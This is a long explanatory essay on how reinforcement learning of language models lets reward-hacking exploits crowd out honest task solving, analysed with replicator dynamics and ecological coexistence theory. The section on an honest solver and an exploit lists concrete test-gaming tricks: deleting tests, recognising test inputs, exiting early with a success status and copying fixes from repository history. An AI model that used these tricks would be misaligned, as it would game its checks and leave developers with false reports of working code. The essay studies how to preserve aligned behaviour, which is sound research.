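# Preserving rare aligned behaviours when higher-reward exploits compete with them in training

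## How a behaviour can be crowded out during training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more frequent. Developers of large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and coding assistants, use it especially for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers. But when a program has two ways of handling a task and the one its developers want scores lower, training makes that one rarer and may eliminate it.

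Ecologists study a similar problem. Two species that live on the same limited resource tend not to coexist for long unless the weaker one has a niche, meaning conditions or resources in which it competes mainly with its own kind. By analogy, a training procedure might include something that works like a niche, so that a desirable behaviour survives alongside a rival that earns more reward. Judging that idea requires a fairly exact account of how crowding out happens, and the simplest version takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

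### Policies, rewards and updates

The program being trained is called the policy. It is a rule, here usually a neural network, that selects actions or, in a language model, produces text. A policy can give different answers to the same prompt because it assigns probabilities to possible continuations and samples from them. Each sampled attempt is called a rollout. Calvin University's course slides, *Training Pipeline*, use the term for everything from the prompt to the end of the response, including any calls to software tools and their results. The reward is the number that the scoring procedure assigns to a rollout.

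Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic training cycle. The policy generates answers to prompts from a training set, a reward model scores them, and an optimiser takes a gradient step, or update, which slightly changes the network's weights to make well-scored answers more probable.

In that version of the cycle, the scorer is a second neural network that developers train on human rankings of answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term introduced by *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces this network with an automatic check. A rollout that passes the check earns a fixed reward, and any other rollout earns zero. The check may be a theorem prover or a unit test, a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the output with the expected one; *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists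 both. Automatic checks are cheaper and more consistent than human raters, but they miss anything they don't test for. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the verifier rewards every response it accepts, whether correct or hacked.

The most common algorithm for turning these rewards into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy produces a group of rollouts, 64 in the DeepSeekMath training run. The algorithm scores each rollout, then calculates its advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one, so whether a rollout gains or loses probability depends on how the others did on the same prompt. A further term, the KL penalty, penalizes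 moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Older methods train an extra network, the critic, to estimate how well a rollout should do. GRPO needs no critic and so, as *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) notes, uses less memory and computation.

### An honest solver and an exploit

In programming tasks, fixing a bug can compete with cheating the tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual set-up. Developers take a real bug report from a public software project, restore the code to its state before the fix, and give the model the report. The reward depends on hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. A model can also pass such tests without fixing anything. Known tricks include deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and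 exiting early with a status that signals success. Sometimes the repository still contains later history, and the model can look up the real fix.

Such tricks are called exploits, or reward hacks, and they earn high reward without doing what the developers intended. An aligned behaviour does what the developers intended, such as solving the task honestly. Suppose a policy uses only two behaviours on these tasks. Honest solving passes the tests 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. The exploit always passes, for an average of 1.0. The reward gap, which is the exploit's average minus the honest average, is 0.4.

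A GRPO group of ten rollouts might contain five exploits, all of which pass, and five honest attempts, three of which pass. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the group average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Every passing rollout, honest or not, gets an advantage of (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = 0.5, and each of the two failures gets −2. Honest solving is crowded out because of these failures, which bring the average advantage of the five honest rollouts down to −0.5, compared with +0.5 for the exploits.

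Over many updates these small pushes add up, and the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory, gives an idealised account of the sum. Write p for a behaviour's share, meaning the fraction of sampled answers that show it, r for its average reward, and R for the average reward over everything the policy currently does. Then

dp/dt = p × (r − R)

A share grows in proportion to its reward minus the average, and shrinks if its reward lies below the average. In the two-behaviour example, with p as the honest share, R is 0.6p + 1.0(1 − p), and substitution gives

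dp/dt = −0.4 × p × (1 − p)

This equation is easier to follow using the logarithm of the ratio of the honest share to the exploit share, ln(p / (1 − p)), which falls by 0.4 per unit of time whatever the current shares. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) derives the same relation for language-model training, where the log-ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the difference in their scores. An extra term appears when the objective also rewards spreading probability over many answers.

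From an even split, the log-ratio falls from 0 to −4 in ten units of time. The ratio is then about 0.018, which leaves honest solving with 1.8% of the answers, while the average reward has risen from 0.8 to 0.99. After twenty units honest solving has 0.03%. A head start for honest solving delays this only briefly. If the exploit begins at 1% of answers, it reaches half the answers after about 11.5 units, and ten units later honest solving again has 1.8%. Displacement is this fall in one behaviour's share because training reinforces a rival more strongly.

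The unit of time here is arbitrary, since it depends on the size of the updates, and real algorithms do not follow the equation exactly. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, had to alter the ordinary policy-gradient update to make a neural network follow it. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives what GRPO does instead, leaving the KL penalty aside. Its formula for two classes of answer has an additional factor of p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at an even split and only about 0.018 once honest solving has fallen to 1.8%. With the numbers of the two-behaviour example, the honest share still falls, but eventually in proportion to the inverse square of training time, which is much slower than the exponential decline of the replicator equation. A behaviour that has become rare would be equally slow to return if the rewards later turned in its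 favour.

### Populations, mixtures and rare occasions

In a population of separate policies, a behaviour's "share" is the fraction of policies that behave that way. In a mixture, where one policy produces several behaviours with different probabilities, it is the fraction of that policy's answers that show the behaviour. The replicator equation covers both. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) explain in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* that if each member of a population always behaves in one way, drawing a member at random is equivalent to drawing an action from one policy with matching probabilities.

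Honest behaviour is much easier to preserve in a population of separate policies than in a mixture of behaviours within one model. An honest policy in a population has its own weights, so a developer can save it, copy it or exempt it from further training. The behaviours in a mixture share weights, so an update that strengthens the exploit on one prompt may weaken honest solving on another.

The word "rare" is also ambiguous, because a behaviour can be rare when few tasks call for it or when the model seldom produces it on the tasks that do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a sampled answer to a particular query shows a particular behaviour. The behaviour's overall frequency depends on both this probability and how often the relevant queries arrive. If one task in a thousand has a broken test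 and the model reports it every time, reports appear in 0.1% of rollouts. Honest solving that survives in 0.1% of rollouts on ordinary tasks has the same overall frequency, but this is far worse, because a competing behaviour has replaced it on nearly all the prompts where it should appear.

A seldom-needed behaviour can still disappear. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition mathematics and then gave them problems with no answer, for instance because a necessary number was missing. After ordinary training, the models gave the correct response, "I don't know", on at most 2% of the unanswerable problems in the researchers' own test set. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, the rate rose to between 73% and 90% in three of the models, though accuracy on solvable problems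 fell somewhat. In the fourth, a small model specialised in mathematics, the rate rose only from 0% to 1%.

Admitting ignorance had earned nothing on solvable problems, and the habit of answering evidently spread to prompts where it was wrong. The fix was comparatively easy because, unlike in the coding example, the aligned behaviour earned the most reward as soon as training included unanswerable problems. On those problems, "I don't know" earned the full reward and any other answer earned zero.

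### When the aligned behaviour earns less

Whether the aligned behaviour survives therefore depends on how its reward compares with the exploit's on the same prompts. If its reward is higher, ordinary training favours it and the exploit declines. If the rewards are equal, training favours neither and the outcome depends on chance, which is how a model can lose most of its variety even among equally rewarded correct answers. If its reward is lower, training pushes its share down from any level between zero and one. This is the hard case, and it includes the two-behaviour example.

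Rad and colleagues find the same division in their analysis of faulty checkers. They subtract the rate at which a checker passes bad solutions from the rate at which it passes good ones. A positive result means training improves the policy, zero means no systematic change, and a negative result means bad solutions take over. Honest solving and the exploit would give 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The researchers also trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python code while corrupting its rewards by set amounts. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the bad solutions were ordinary wrong answers rewarded because of artificial errors, so the experiment does not show how readily a model finds an exploit by itself.

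A behaviour that earns less can still persist if rewards depend on how common each behaviour is. Bouteiller and colleagues simulate the Hawk-Dove game, in which two hawks that meet injure each other. Once hawks are common, a dove does better than a hawk, so both types persist. Test suite rewards lack this dependence. An exploit that makes the tests pass still earns 1.0 when every other rollout uses it too, so the gap of 0.4 remains however rare honest solving becomes. In ecological terms, the two behaviours have complete niche overlap, meaning each competes with the other as strongly as with itself. Giving honest solving its own niche would require changing the training procedure.

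### What would count as preservation

Such a change must at least give honest solving a positive share that is large enough to show up in samples. The replicator equation never takes a share all the way to zero, but training uses finite groups of rollouts. At an honest share of 1.8%, about three in ten groups of 64 rollouts would contain no honest attempt, and at 0.03% about 98 in 100 would contain none. In a group of only successful exploits, every advantage is zero, so the rewards in that group do nothing to bring honest solving back. Rad and colleagues show that RLVR cannot create a behaviour that the policy never samples, so a share of exactly zero is permanent.

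A positive honest share is weak evidence by itself, since training may just have stopped early. A stricter criterion is recovery when rare, which can be tested by reducing the honest share to, say, 1% and continuing training to see whether it rises. Without some added mechanism it would keep shrinking, because under the replicator equation a very rare honest behaviour has a growth rate of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4.

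The deployed system must also use the behaviour. A population might keep an honest policy throughout training, only for the developer to release the member with the highest reward, an exploiter. In a mixture, the behaviour might be too rare to be useful. Jones and colleagues consider harmful behaviours, for which even a tiny probability is alarming, because something that happens once in 10,000 answers will almost certainly happen at least once in 100,000. If honest solving were that rare, about 99,990 of those 100,000 answers would be exploits. To be useful, honest solving needs either a large share of the answers on tasks that call for it or a way of being selected at the right moment, and selection by the training reward would pick the exploit.

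## What ecology says about when competitors coexist

Ecologists have worked for almost a century on how a weaker competitor can survive beside a stronger one. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) traces the theory back to the equations of Lotka and Volterra and to Gause, whose tests of those equations popularised the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that species must differ in their needs, or niches, to coexist. Levin later generalised the principle mathematically. In a large class of models, the number of species that coexist stably at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of limiting factors. A limiting factor is anything that affects growth and itself depends on how many individuals there are, such as a food supply or a predator.

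*Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) illustrates exclusion with two species that compete for nest sites. Each species has a birth rate b and a death rate m, and its offspring need an empty site. The growth rate per individual is therefore b × F − m, where F is the fraction of sites that are empty. Suppose both birth rates are 1, while the death rate is 0.2 for the stronger species and 0.3 for the weaker. The stronger species grows until only 20% of the sites are empty. The weaker one needs 30% to break even, so its growth rate is then 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and it eventually disappears.

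### The test of mutual invasion

With only one limiting factor, the weaker species always loses. The Lotka-Volterra competition equations also cover species that share some limiting factors and not others. For two species with abundances n₁ and n₂, the growth rates per individual are

growth rate of species 1 = b₁ − a₁₁n₁ − a₁₂n₂

growth rate of species 2 = b₂ − a₂₁n₁ − a₂₂n₂

Here b is a species' growth rate without competition. The a's are competition coefficients. For example, a₁₂ is how much each individual of species 2 lowers the growth rate of species 1, and a₁₁ is how much each individual of species 1 lowers its own species' growth rate.

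To find out whether species 1 can persist, imagine that species 2 has the habitat to itself and has stopped growing. Setting its growth rate to zero gives n₂ = b₂/a₂₂. Now a few individuals of species 1 arrive, too few to affect anything. Their growth rate is

b₁ − a₁₂ × b₂/a₂₂

This is the invasion growth rate, which also appears in the derivation in *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology*. If it is positive, species 1 recovers whenever it becomes rare. If it is negative, species 1 dwindles. Swapping the labels gives the invasion growth rate of species 2. When both are positive, each species can invade the other, and in this two-species model they coexist. The two conditions combine into one:

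a₁₂/a₂₂ < b₁/b₂ < a₁₁/a₂₁

Multiplying every part by √(a₂₂a₂₁ / (a₁₁a₁₂)) turns this into the form that ecologists associate with Peter Chesson, the main architect of the modern theory:

ρ < f₁/f₂ < 1/ρ

where

ρ = √(a₁₂a₂₁ / (a₁₁a₂₂))

f₁/f₂ = (b₁/b₂) × √(a₂₂a₂₁ / (a₁₁a₁₂))

The niche overlap, ρ, compares the competition between species with the competition within them. It equals 0 if the species don't compete with each other and 1 if, on average, competition between them is as strong as competition within them. The fitness ratio f₁/f₂ compares the species' growth rates, adjusted for each one's sensitivity to competition. Barabás and colleagues prefer the term "competitive advantage", because in evolutionary biology a species' fitness is its long-term growth rate, which is zero for every species that persists.

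The inequality also holds for some related models. *An Experimental Validation Test of Ecological Coexistence Theory to Forecast Extinction* uses it with a different growth equation to forecast the temperature at which one fruit fly species would drive out another.

The two-behaviour example fits these equations if b₁ = 0.6, the honest behaviour's reward, and b₂ = 1.0, the exploit's. Suppose each individual lowers its own species' growth rate by 1 and the other's by ρ. The fitness ratio is then 0.6, and whether the two species coexist depends on the overlap, ρ.

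| Niche overlap ρ | Invasion growth rate of the weaker species (0.6 − ρ) | Its final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.4 | 0% |
| 0.7 | −0.1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | +0.3 | 27% |
| 0 | +0.6 | 37.5% |

At an overlap of 0.5, the species coexist because their fitness ratio lies between the required bounds of 0.5 and 2. At an overlap of 0.7, the lower bound rises to 0.7, which is above their ratio, so the weaker species dies out. At complete overlap, the weaker species' growth rate when rare is −0.4, the same as the replicator equation gave for honest solving when rare.

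The weaker species can pass the invasion test and coexist, but still end up with too small a share to be useful. At an overlap of 0.59, just inside the boundary for coexistence, its final share is about 1.5%.

### Equalising and stabilising mechanisms

The inequality suggests two ways to help the weaker species. Equalising mechanisms bring the fitness ratio closer to 1. Stabilising mechanisms make each species limit itself more than it limits its rival, which lowers the overlap.

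Equalising can decide the outcome when there is already some stabilisation. At an overlap of 0.7, raising b₁ from 0.6 to 0.8 moves the fitness ratio inside the bounds, and the weaker species survives. At complete overlap, raising b₁ in this way only delays the weaker species' exclusion. With every competition coefficient equal to 1, both species lose the same amount, n₁ + n₂, from their growth rates. This loss cancels when we subtract one rate from the other, so the logarithm of the ratio n₁/n₂ changes at the constant rate b₁ − b₂, as it does under the replicator equation. With b₁ at 0.9 instead of 0.6, the weaker species takes forty units of time rather than ten to fall from half the community to 1.8%. In training, raising the honest pass rate from 60% to 90% would have the same effect if the exploit still passed every time.

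Equal fitness alone does not protect either species, because it does not help a species recover after becoming rare by chance. Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) makes this point about models of "unstable coexistence", in which diversity slowly decays. Work on these models had focused almost entirely on equalising mechanisms. Chesson still says that equalising mechanisms contribute to stable coexistence, because a large fitness difference can cancel the benefit of stabilisation.

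In practice, a species' fitness and its overlap with competitors are hard to adjust separately. The competition coefficients appear in both formulas, and Barabás and colleagues warn that most changes to a species alter both. They therefore reject the argument that very similar species coexist easily because they have almost equal fitness and need little stabilisation. If two species differ by a small amount δ in one trait, such as body size, the weaker one's disadvantage is generally proportional to δ, but stabilisation is proportional to δ². Halving the difference then halves the disadvantage but cuts stabilisation to a quarter, so below some minimum difference the weaker species loses.

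### Changing conditions

In the nest-site model, storms that clear sites at random change neither which species wins nor how fast it excludes the other. F fluctuates, but the difference between the growth rates is always (F − 0.3) − (F − 0.2) = −0.1. Ecologists argued for a long time that such disturbances slow or prevent exclusion by keeping the stronger species in check, but here the storms change both growth rates equally.

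Intuitively, competing species should be able to coexist if each has periods in which it does better than the others. *Coexistence in the face of uncertainty* (2015) describes this intuition and credits Chesson and collaborators with working out when it is correct.

An example with fluctuating training rewards shows why such periods are not enough. Suppose honest solving always earns 0.6, while the exploit earns 1.0 for three units of time and then nothing for one unit because the developers have blocked it, and the cycle repeats. Under the replicator equation, the log-ratio of honest to exploit share falls by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and then recovers by 0.6. The ratio therefore shrinks every cycle, even though honest solving earns more a quarter of the time, because its average reward of 0.6 is below the exploit's 0.75. If the developers blocked the exploit for more than 40% of the time, its average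 reward would fall below 0.6 and it would die out instead. No such schedule gives both behaviours an advantage when rare.

Variation maintains coexistence only if it helps whichever species is rare. Chesson's theory includes three mechanisms that can do this: the storage effect, relative nonlinearity and fitness-density covariance.

#### The storage effect

The storage effect depends on species doing well at different times. Barabás and colleagues give the example of two birds competing for nest sites, one specialized for the wet season and the other for the dry season. When the common species has a good season, it fills the sites, so its members compete with each other. The rare species has its good season when competition is weak.

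Varying the birth rates in the nest-site model produces this effect. If both birth rates have the same average and the same variance σ², the weaker species' invasion growth rate becomes approximately

−0.1 + η × σ² × (1 − τ)

where η measures how strongly the common species' birth rate reduces the number of empty sites, and τ is the correlation between the two birth rates. The weaker species can invade if the second term exceeds 0.1. If both species have the same good years, τ is 1 and the benefit vanishes.

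A further requirement is that competition and environment interact, meaning that competition affects growth differently in good times than in bad. In the nest-site model this happens because the birth rate multiplies the fraction of empty sites. Ecologists often explain this requirement by saying that organisms "store" the gains of good years as dormant seeds or long-lived adults. *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure* (2022) disputes that explanation on the basis of the effect's mathematical definition, which depends on the interaction. The nest-site model supports the objection, since it has a storage effect without seeds or separate life stages.

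#### Relative nonlinearity

Relative nonlinearity applies when species respond to the same fluctuating factor with differently shaped curves. One predator might do best on a steady supply of prey, while another gains more from occasional gluts. *Coexistence in spatiotemporally fluctuating environments* (2022) defines the mechanism as an advantage that rare species gain by specialising on variation in such factors.

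For the species to coexist, their curves must differ, and each species, when common, must also change the fluctuations in a way that helps the other. The species that benefits from fluctuations must dampen them, and its rival, which does better in steady conditions, must leave larger ones. If the amount of variation were fixed, it would just help one species and hurt the other.

The replicator equation contains neither of these mechanisms. Every behaviour grows at its own reward minus the same average reward, so competition has the same effect in good times and bad, and all behaviours respond to it along the same curve. This leaves only the average reward gap between behaviours to determine which ones persist.

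#### Fitness-density covariance

A rare species can grow overall despite a negative average growth rate across habitats if enough of its members live where it does well. Suppose it grows at +0.2 in one habitat and −0.4 in another of equal size, for an average of −0.1. If 80% of its members live in the better habitat, the whole population grows at 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.08. The difference between +0.08 and −0.1, which is 0.18, is the fitness-density covariance, a measure of how strongly individuals concentrate where they do well.

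For two species to coexist, the rarer one must be more concentrated in its favourable places than the common one is in its own. Barabás and colleagues describe two identical patches, with each species drawn to a different one, say by smell. The common species depletes the food in its preferred patch, while the rare one gathers in the other, where food is left over. If neither species distinguishes between the patches, the mechanism disappears, because the patches are then effectively a single habitat.

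*Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026) models such an invasion under conditions that vary over both space and time. The invader's mean fitness is negative throughout, and at first its numbers fall. Its members then accumulate in the patches where they are currently doing well. Eventually the covariance between local abundance and fitness outweighs the negative mean, and the invader establishes itself.

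### A field test and other measurements

These ideas are hard to test outdoors because a researcher cannot simply remove a species' niche. Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009), in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, approximated this with ten species of annual plants on serpentine soil in California. They measured the plants' survival and seed production and fitted a population model to the results. They then calculated how fast each species would grow if it limited its competitors as strongly as itself, which corresponds to complete niche overlap. These growth rates differed by several orders of magnitude. In a simulation using this version of the model, one sage species made up 99.9% of the community within 15 years.

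They also imposed those growth rates on real plots. Every plot started with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided equally by weight among the ten species. In the control plots, the researchers based each new sowing on the seeds the plants had produced. In the niche-removal plots, they sowed the mixture the model predicted for a community without niche differences. After two generations, Shannon diversity, an index that is high when there are many species in fairly equal numbers, was one third lower in the niche-removal plots than in the controls.

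Another part of the work tested more directly whether species recover when rare, by varying how common each one was. *Niche and neutral controls over the coexistence of serpentine annual plants* describes plots in which each of the ten species made up from 1% to 100% of the community. Levine and HilleRisLambers report that niche differences increased a species' growth when it became rare, as the theory requires.

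Niches were "removed" only in a model, so the diversity result is no more reliable than the calculated growth rates. Pacific Standard's *A Question of Biodiversity* reports Levine's impression that about 90% of colleagues found the approach elegant and about 10% did not believe it. The experiment with different starting shares is more persuasive because it showed the advantage of rarity in living plants.

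Other measurements suggest that the strength of stabilisation varies widely. Barabás and colleagues review a study of long-lived plants in five North American grasslands, where the average fitness ratio was 1.5 and the average overlap was only 0.29, well within the bounds for coexistence. For algae in a laboratory vessel with a constant supply of nutrients, nearly all the fitness ratios were below 1.3, but overlaps ranged from 0.65 to 1.1, and only about half the species were expected to coexist. The algae were more evenly matched than the grassland plants but had fewer ways to differ in such a uniform environment. In two American deserts, the storage effect raised the invasion growth rates of annual plants by about 0.05 to 0.06 per year.

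These estimates also depend on where and when researchers make them. Two later studies of Californian serpentine plants implied that most pairs of species should not be able to coexist. Barabás and colleagues attribute this partly to measuring at a single time and place, which misses any mechanism that relies on variation, and partly to comparing species only in pairs.

### Where the invasion test misleads

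A positive invasion growth rate is an average, so a small population can still die out by chance. Clark and colleagues point out that in any model with random births and deaths, coexistence is only temporary. How long it lasts depends on whether the community tends to return to a state with all its species. If it does, the expected time to extinction grows exponentially with the size of the community, so the risk is often negligible in large communities. If it does not, chance losses matter even in large communities. Long runs of bad conditions make extinction more likely, and stronger environmental fluctuations can raise invasion growth rates while shortening the time that species coexist.

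In a population of twenty policies, the stable share of 12.5% from the table is two or three policies. One unlucky round of selection could eliminate them all, and a positive growth rate could not then restore them.

The invasion test can also give the wrong answer when chance plays no part. Some species decline when their numbers fall below a threshold, for example because individuals can't find mates. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. Two species with Allee effects can coexist indefinitely if both start common, even though neither could invade when rare. A method that fails the invasion test might therefore still preserve a behaviour that starts with a large share, as long as that share never falls below the threshold.

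The opposite error can occur with three or more species. In a community that works like rock-paper-scissors, each species can invade one of the others, but their numbers may swing ever more widely until some come close to extinction. A training run may contain several exploits as well as honest solving, so a behaviour that survives against one competitor may not survive in the full mixture. For larger communities, Clark and colleagues recommend mapping which combinations of species can invade which others, and checking the resulting network for cycles.

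### What carries over to training

A species' relative abundance corresponds to a behaviour's share in training, and its growth rate to the behaviour's reward minus the average reward. Training also has one limiting factor from the start, because the shares must add up to 100% and one behaviour can gain only at the expense of others. By Levin's result, only one competitor can survive when there is one limiting factor.

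Ordinary reward training has no counterpart to a second limited resource or to a species' effect on its own growth, so developers who want these features have to build them in.

Suppose, for instance, that the training procedure charges each behaviour for being common. It subtracts c times a behaviour's current share from that behaviour's reward. With p as the honest share, honest solving earns 0.6 − cp and the exploit earns 1.0 − c(1 − p). When honest solving is very rare, it pays almost nothing and the exploit pays nearly the full charge, so its invasion growth rate is

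0.6 − (1.0 − c) = c − 0.4

Honest solving has an invasion growth rate (its growth rate when rare) of c − 0.4, so it can recover from rarity only if the penalty c exceeds the reward gap of 0.4. The exploit's invasion growth rate is c + 0.4, so the two rates average c. Barabás and colleagues define stabilisation as this kind of average, and coexistence requires it to exceed the weakest competitor's disadvantage, which is 0.4 here.

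The shares settle where the two behaviours earn the same reward after the penalty c, which gives honest solving a share of p = (c − 0.4) / 2c. Honest solving makes up 10% of the answers when c is 0.5 and 30% when c is 1.0. Its share stays below half however large the penalty is, because the penalty applies to honest solving for being common just as it does to the exploit.

Fitness sharing, a technique from evolutionary computation, creates a similar pressure by dividing rewards among candidates that resemble each other. A KL penalty also makes a behaviour's growth depend on its share, but it pulls each share towards its level in the reference policy, whether or not that policy was honest.

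Deep-rooted plants deplete the resources in deep soil without anyone having to classify them, but a training procedure can penalise a behaviour for being common only if it can tell which rollouts show that behaviour.

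## What reward optimisation does to a minority behaviour

Training can make one behaviour rarer relative to another because the other gets more reward, or merely because the other is already more common. The replicator equation allows only for the first cause, since under it the log-ratio of two behaviours' shares changes at a rate that depends only on their rewards. To isolate the second cause, suppose a policy can give two correct answers to a problem, which always get a reward of 1, while every other answer gets 0. Theorists disagree about how GRPO affects the balance between the two correct answers.

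### Equally rewarded answers

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar conclude that GRPO has no systematic effect on the ratio of answer 1 to answer 2, because both receive the same advantage. The ratio can still change by chance, because each update uses a finite batch of rollouts in which one answer may appear more often than expected, and nothing later corrects the imbalance. They describe this neutral drift with a Wright-Fisher model, which population geneticists use for gene variants that don't affect survival. The answers' shares change randomly, more slowly when batches are large, until one answer or a small group of answers has all the probability.

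Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, conclude that the more common answer gains on average. With p₁ and p₂ as the two shares, they find that the expected change in ln(p₁ / p₂) at each update is

η × A⁺ × K × (p₁ − p₂)

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage of a correct rollout and K is the number of rollouts per prompt. If answer 1 starts ahead, the expression is positive and its lead grows.

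The two results differ because they model the update differently. Lochab and colleagues give each answer a score and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score, an arrangement called a softmax. A plain gradient step then changes an answer's score in proportion to

p × (r − R)

where r is the answer's reward and R the policy's average reward, as before. The factor p appears because a common answer turns up in more rollouts and so contributes to more of the update. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar instead let the probabilities themselves follow the replicator equation. Hennes and colleagues show that this corresponds to a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities. On softmax scores, the natural gradient cancels the factor p.

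For example, suppose correct answers 1 and 2 have 20% and 10% of the probability and failures have the remaining 70%, so R is 0.3. Under the replicator equation, both correct answers grow at a rate of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so their ratio stays at 2 to 1. Under the plain gradient, the score of answer 1 rises at 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and that of answer 2 at 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so their log-ratio grows at 0.07. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for a mixture of fixed policies in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Among policies that share the highest reward, the plain gradient keeps increasing the ratio of any initially more common policy to any less common one.

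A real language model fits neither description exactly, because its answers share weights instead of each having a separate score to adjust. But GRPO does not use natural gradients, so the plain-gradient description is probably closer, and under it a behaviour is at a disadvantage simply because it is rare.

The effect on equally good answers varies with the training method. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also analyse STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which trains a model on its own correct solutions. In their model, the log-ratio of two correct answers' probabilities, p₁ and p₂, changes at a rate of (p₁ − p₂) divided by the total probability of correct answers, which in the example is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. The more probable answer therefore comes to dominate, even under replicator dynamics. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, tends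 to even out the probabilities of the preferred ones, though noise can still leave a few of them dominant.

### How a rare answer drops out of the samples

Lochab and colleagues break the collapse into four steps. An answer with probability p appears on average K × p times in a group of K rollouts, so common answers supply more of the samples. Every correct rollout gets the same advantage, so the answer with more samples also gets the larger total update. That update raises its probability, which gives it a larger share of the next group. Eventually most groups contain no example of the less common answer, so its score stays the same while the scores of competing answers rise.

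One experiment used GRPO to train a policy with only 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, for 300 steps, with five random seeds from each of three starting points. When the probabilities of the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs. The same happened from a much milder imbalance of 1.5:1.2:1. From an even start, one output still came to dominate in every run, but it was the same output in three runs and each of the other two in one run. Nearly all the probability stayed on correct outputs throughout, so the average reward did not reveal that the other correct outputs were being lost.

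These runs also test the two accounts against each other. Under neutral drift, an answer's chance of winning equals its initial share of the correct answers. The most common output would then win all five runs with a probability of about 6% from the 4:2:1 start and about 1% from the milder one, so the probability of both is less than one in a thousand. The outcome fits the plain gradient much better, as expected given that the experiment used softmax scores and ordinary updates. The runs don't show how large the effect is in a language model.

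The advantage A⁺ shrinks as failures become rare, and it is zero in any group where every rollout passes. The common answer's lead therefore grows fastest while the policy is still learning to solve the problem, and only slowly once the policy passes almost every time.

The sampling threshold in the last of the four steps lies at about p = 1/K. The probability that a group contains at least one example of an answer is

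1 − (1 − p)^K

which is close to K × p when p is well below 1/K. For groups of 8, the size Lochab and colleagues use with language models, the threshold is 12.5%, and for groups of 64 it is 1.6%. It is not a sharp boundary. An answer exactly at the threshold still appears in roughly two groups out of three, and one at 0.1% appears in about 6% of groups of 64.

A rare behaviour that has fallen below this threshold can still recover if, in the few groups where it appears, it succeeds and everything else fails. If one rollout in a group of 64 passes and the other 63 fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of √63, or about 7.9, which strongly reinforces it. Lochab and colleagues, whose own training method gives rare correct answers larger updates, call the loss below this threshold irreversible, which is too strong as a general statement.

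When the rest of a group consists of successful exploits, the update either gives a rare honest attempt no reinforcement or strongly penalises it. Suppose a group contains one honest attempt and 63 successful exploits. If the honest attempt passes, all 64 rewards are equal and its advantage is zero. If it fails, its advantage is −7.9. At a pass rate of 60%, its average advantage is about −3.2.

### A common honest behaviour against a rare exploit

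When rewards are unequal, the plain gradient also changes how fast honest solving loses to the exploit, but with only the two behaviours of the running example, it still loses from any starting point. With a third behaviour present, honest solving can instead gain on the exploit. Early in training, a policy often produces attempts that are neither honest solutions nor exploits, such as unfinished or incoherent code, and these always earn 0. Suppose honest solving has a share of 0.20, the exploit 0.02 and these failures 0.78. The average reward is then 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.14, and the two ways of modelling the update give opposite results.

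| Behaviour | Share | Reward minus average | Replicator growth rate | Plain-gradient change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solving | 0.20 | +0.46 | +0.46 | +0.092 |
| Exploit | 0.02 | +0.86 | +0.86 | +0.017 |
| Failures | 0.78 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.109 |

Under the replicator equation, the exploit becomes more common relative to honest solving from the start. The plain gradient instead raises the score of honest solving more than five times as fast as that of the exploit, because the policy samples honest solving ten times as often. Most of the probability lost by the failures goes to honest solving, and the rest goes to the exploit.

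Honest solving keeps its advantage, earning more than the average reward, only while the failures' share is above two thirds of the exploit's. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives a related condition under which the best-rewarded action's score is guaranteed to rise at least as fast as any other's. In this example, the condition requires the exploit's share to be at least 0.75 times the failures' share. The exploit's share starts at 0.02, far below the required 0.585, but the requirement falls as failures become rarer.

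The reversal can be slow. In a numerical simulation that follows the plain gradient, honest solving climbs to about 96% of answers after 90 units of time, and the exploit stays below 3% throughout. The ratio of honest to exploit answers rises from 10 to 1 to a peak of around 55 to 1. The exploit then slowly gains, and it overtakes honest solving after roughly 190 units. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in this kind of model, the share of every policy with less than the highest reward eventually falls towards zero.

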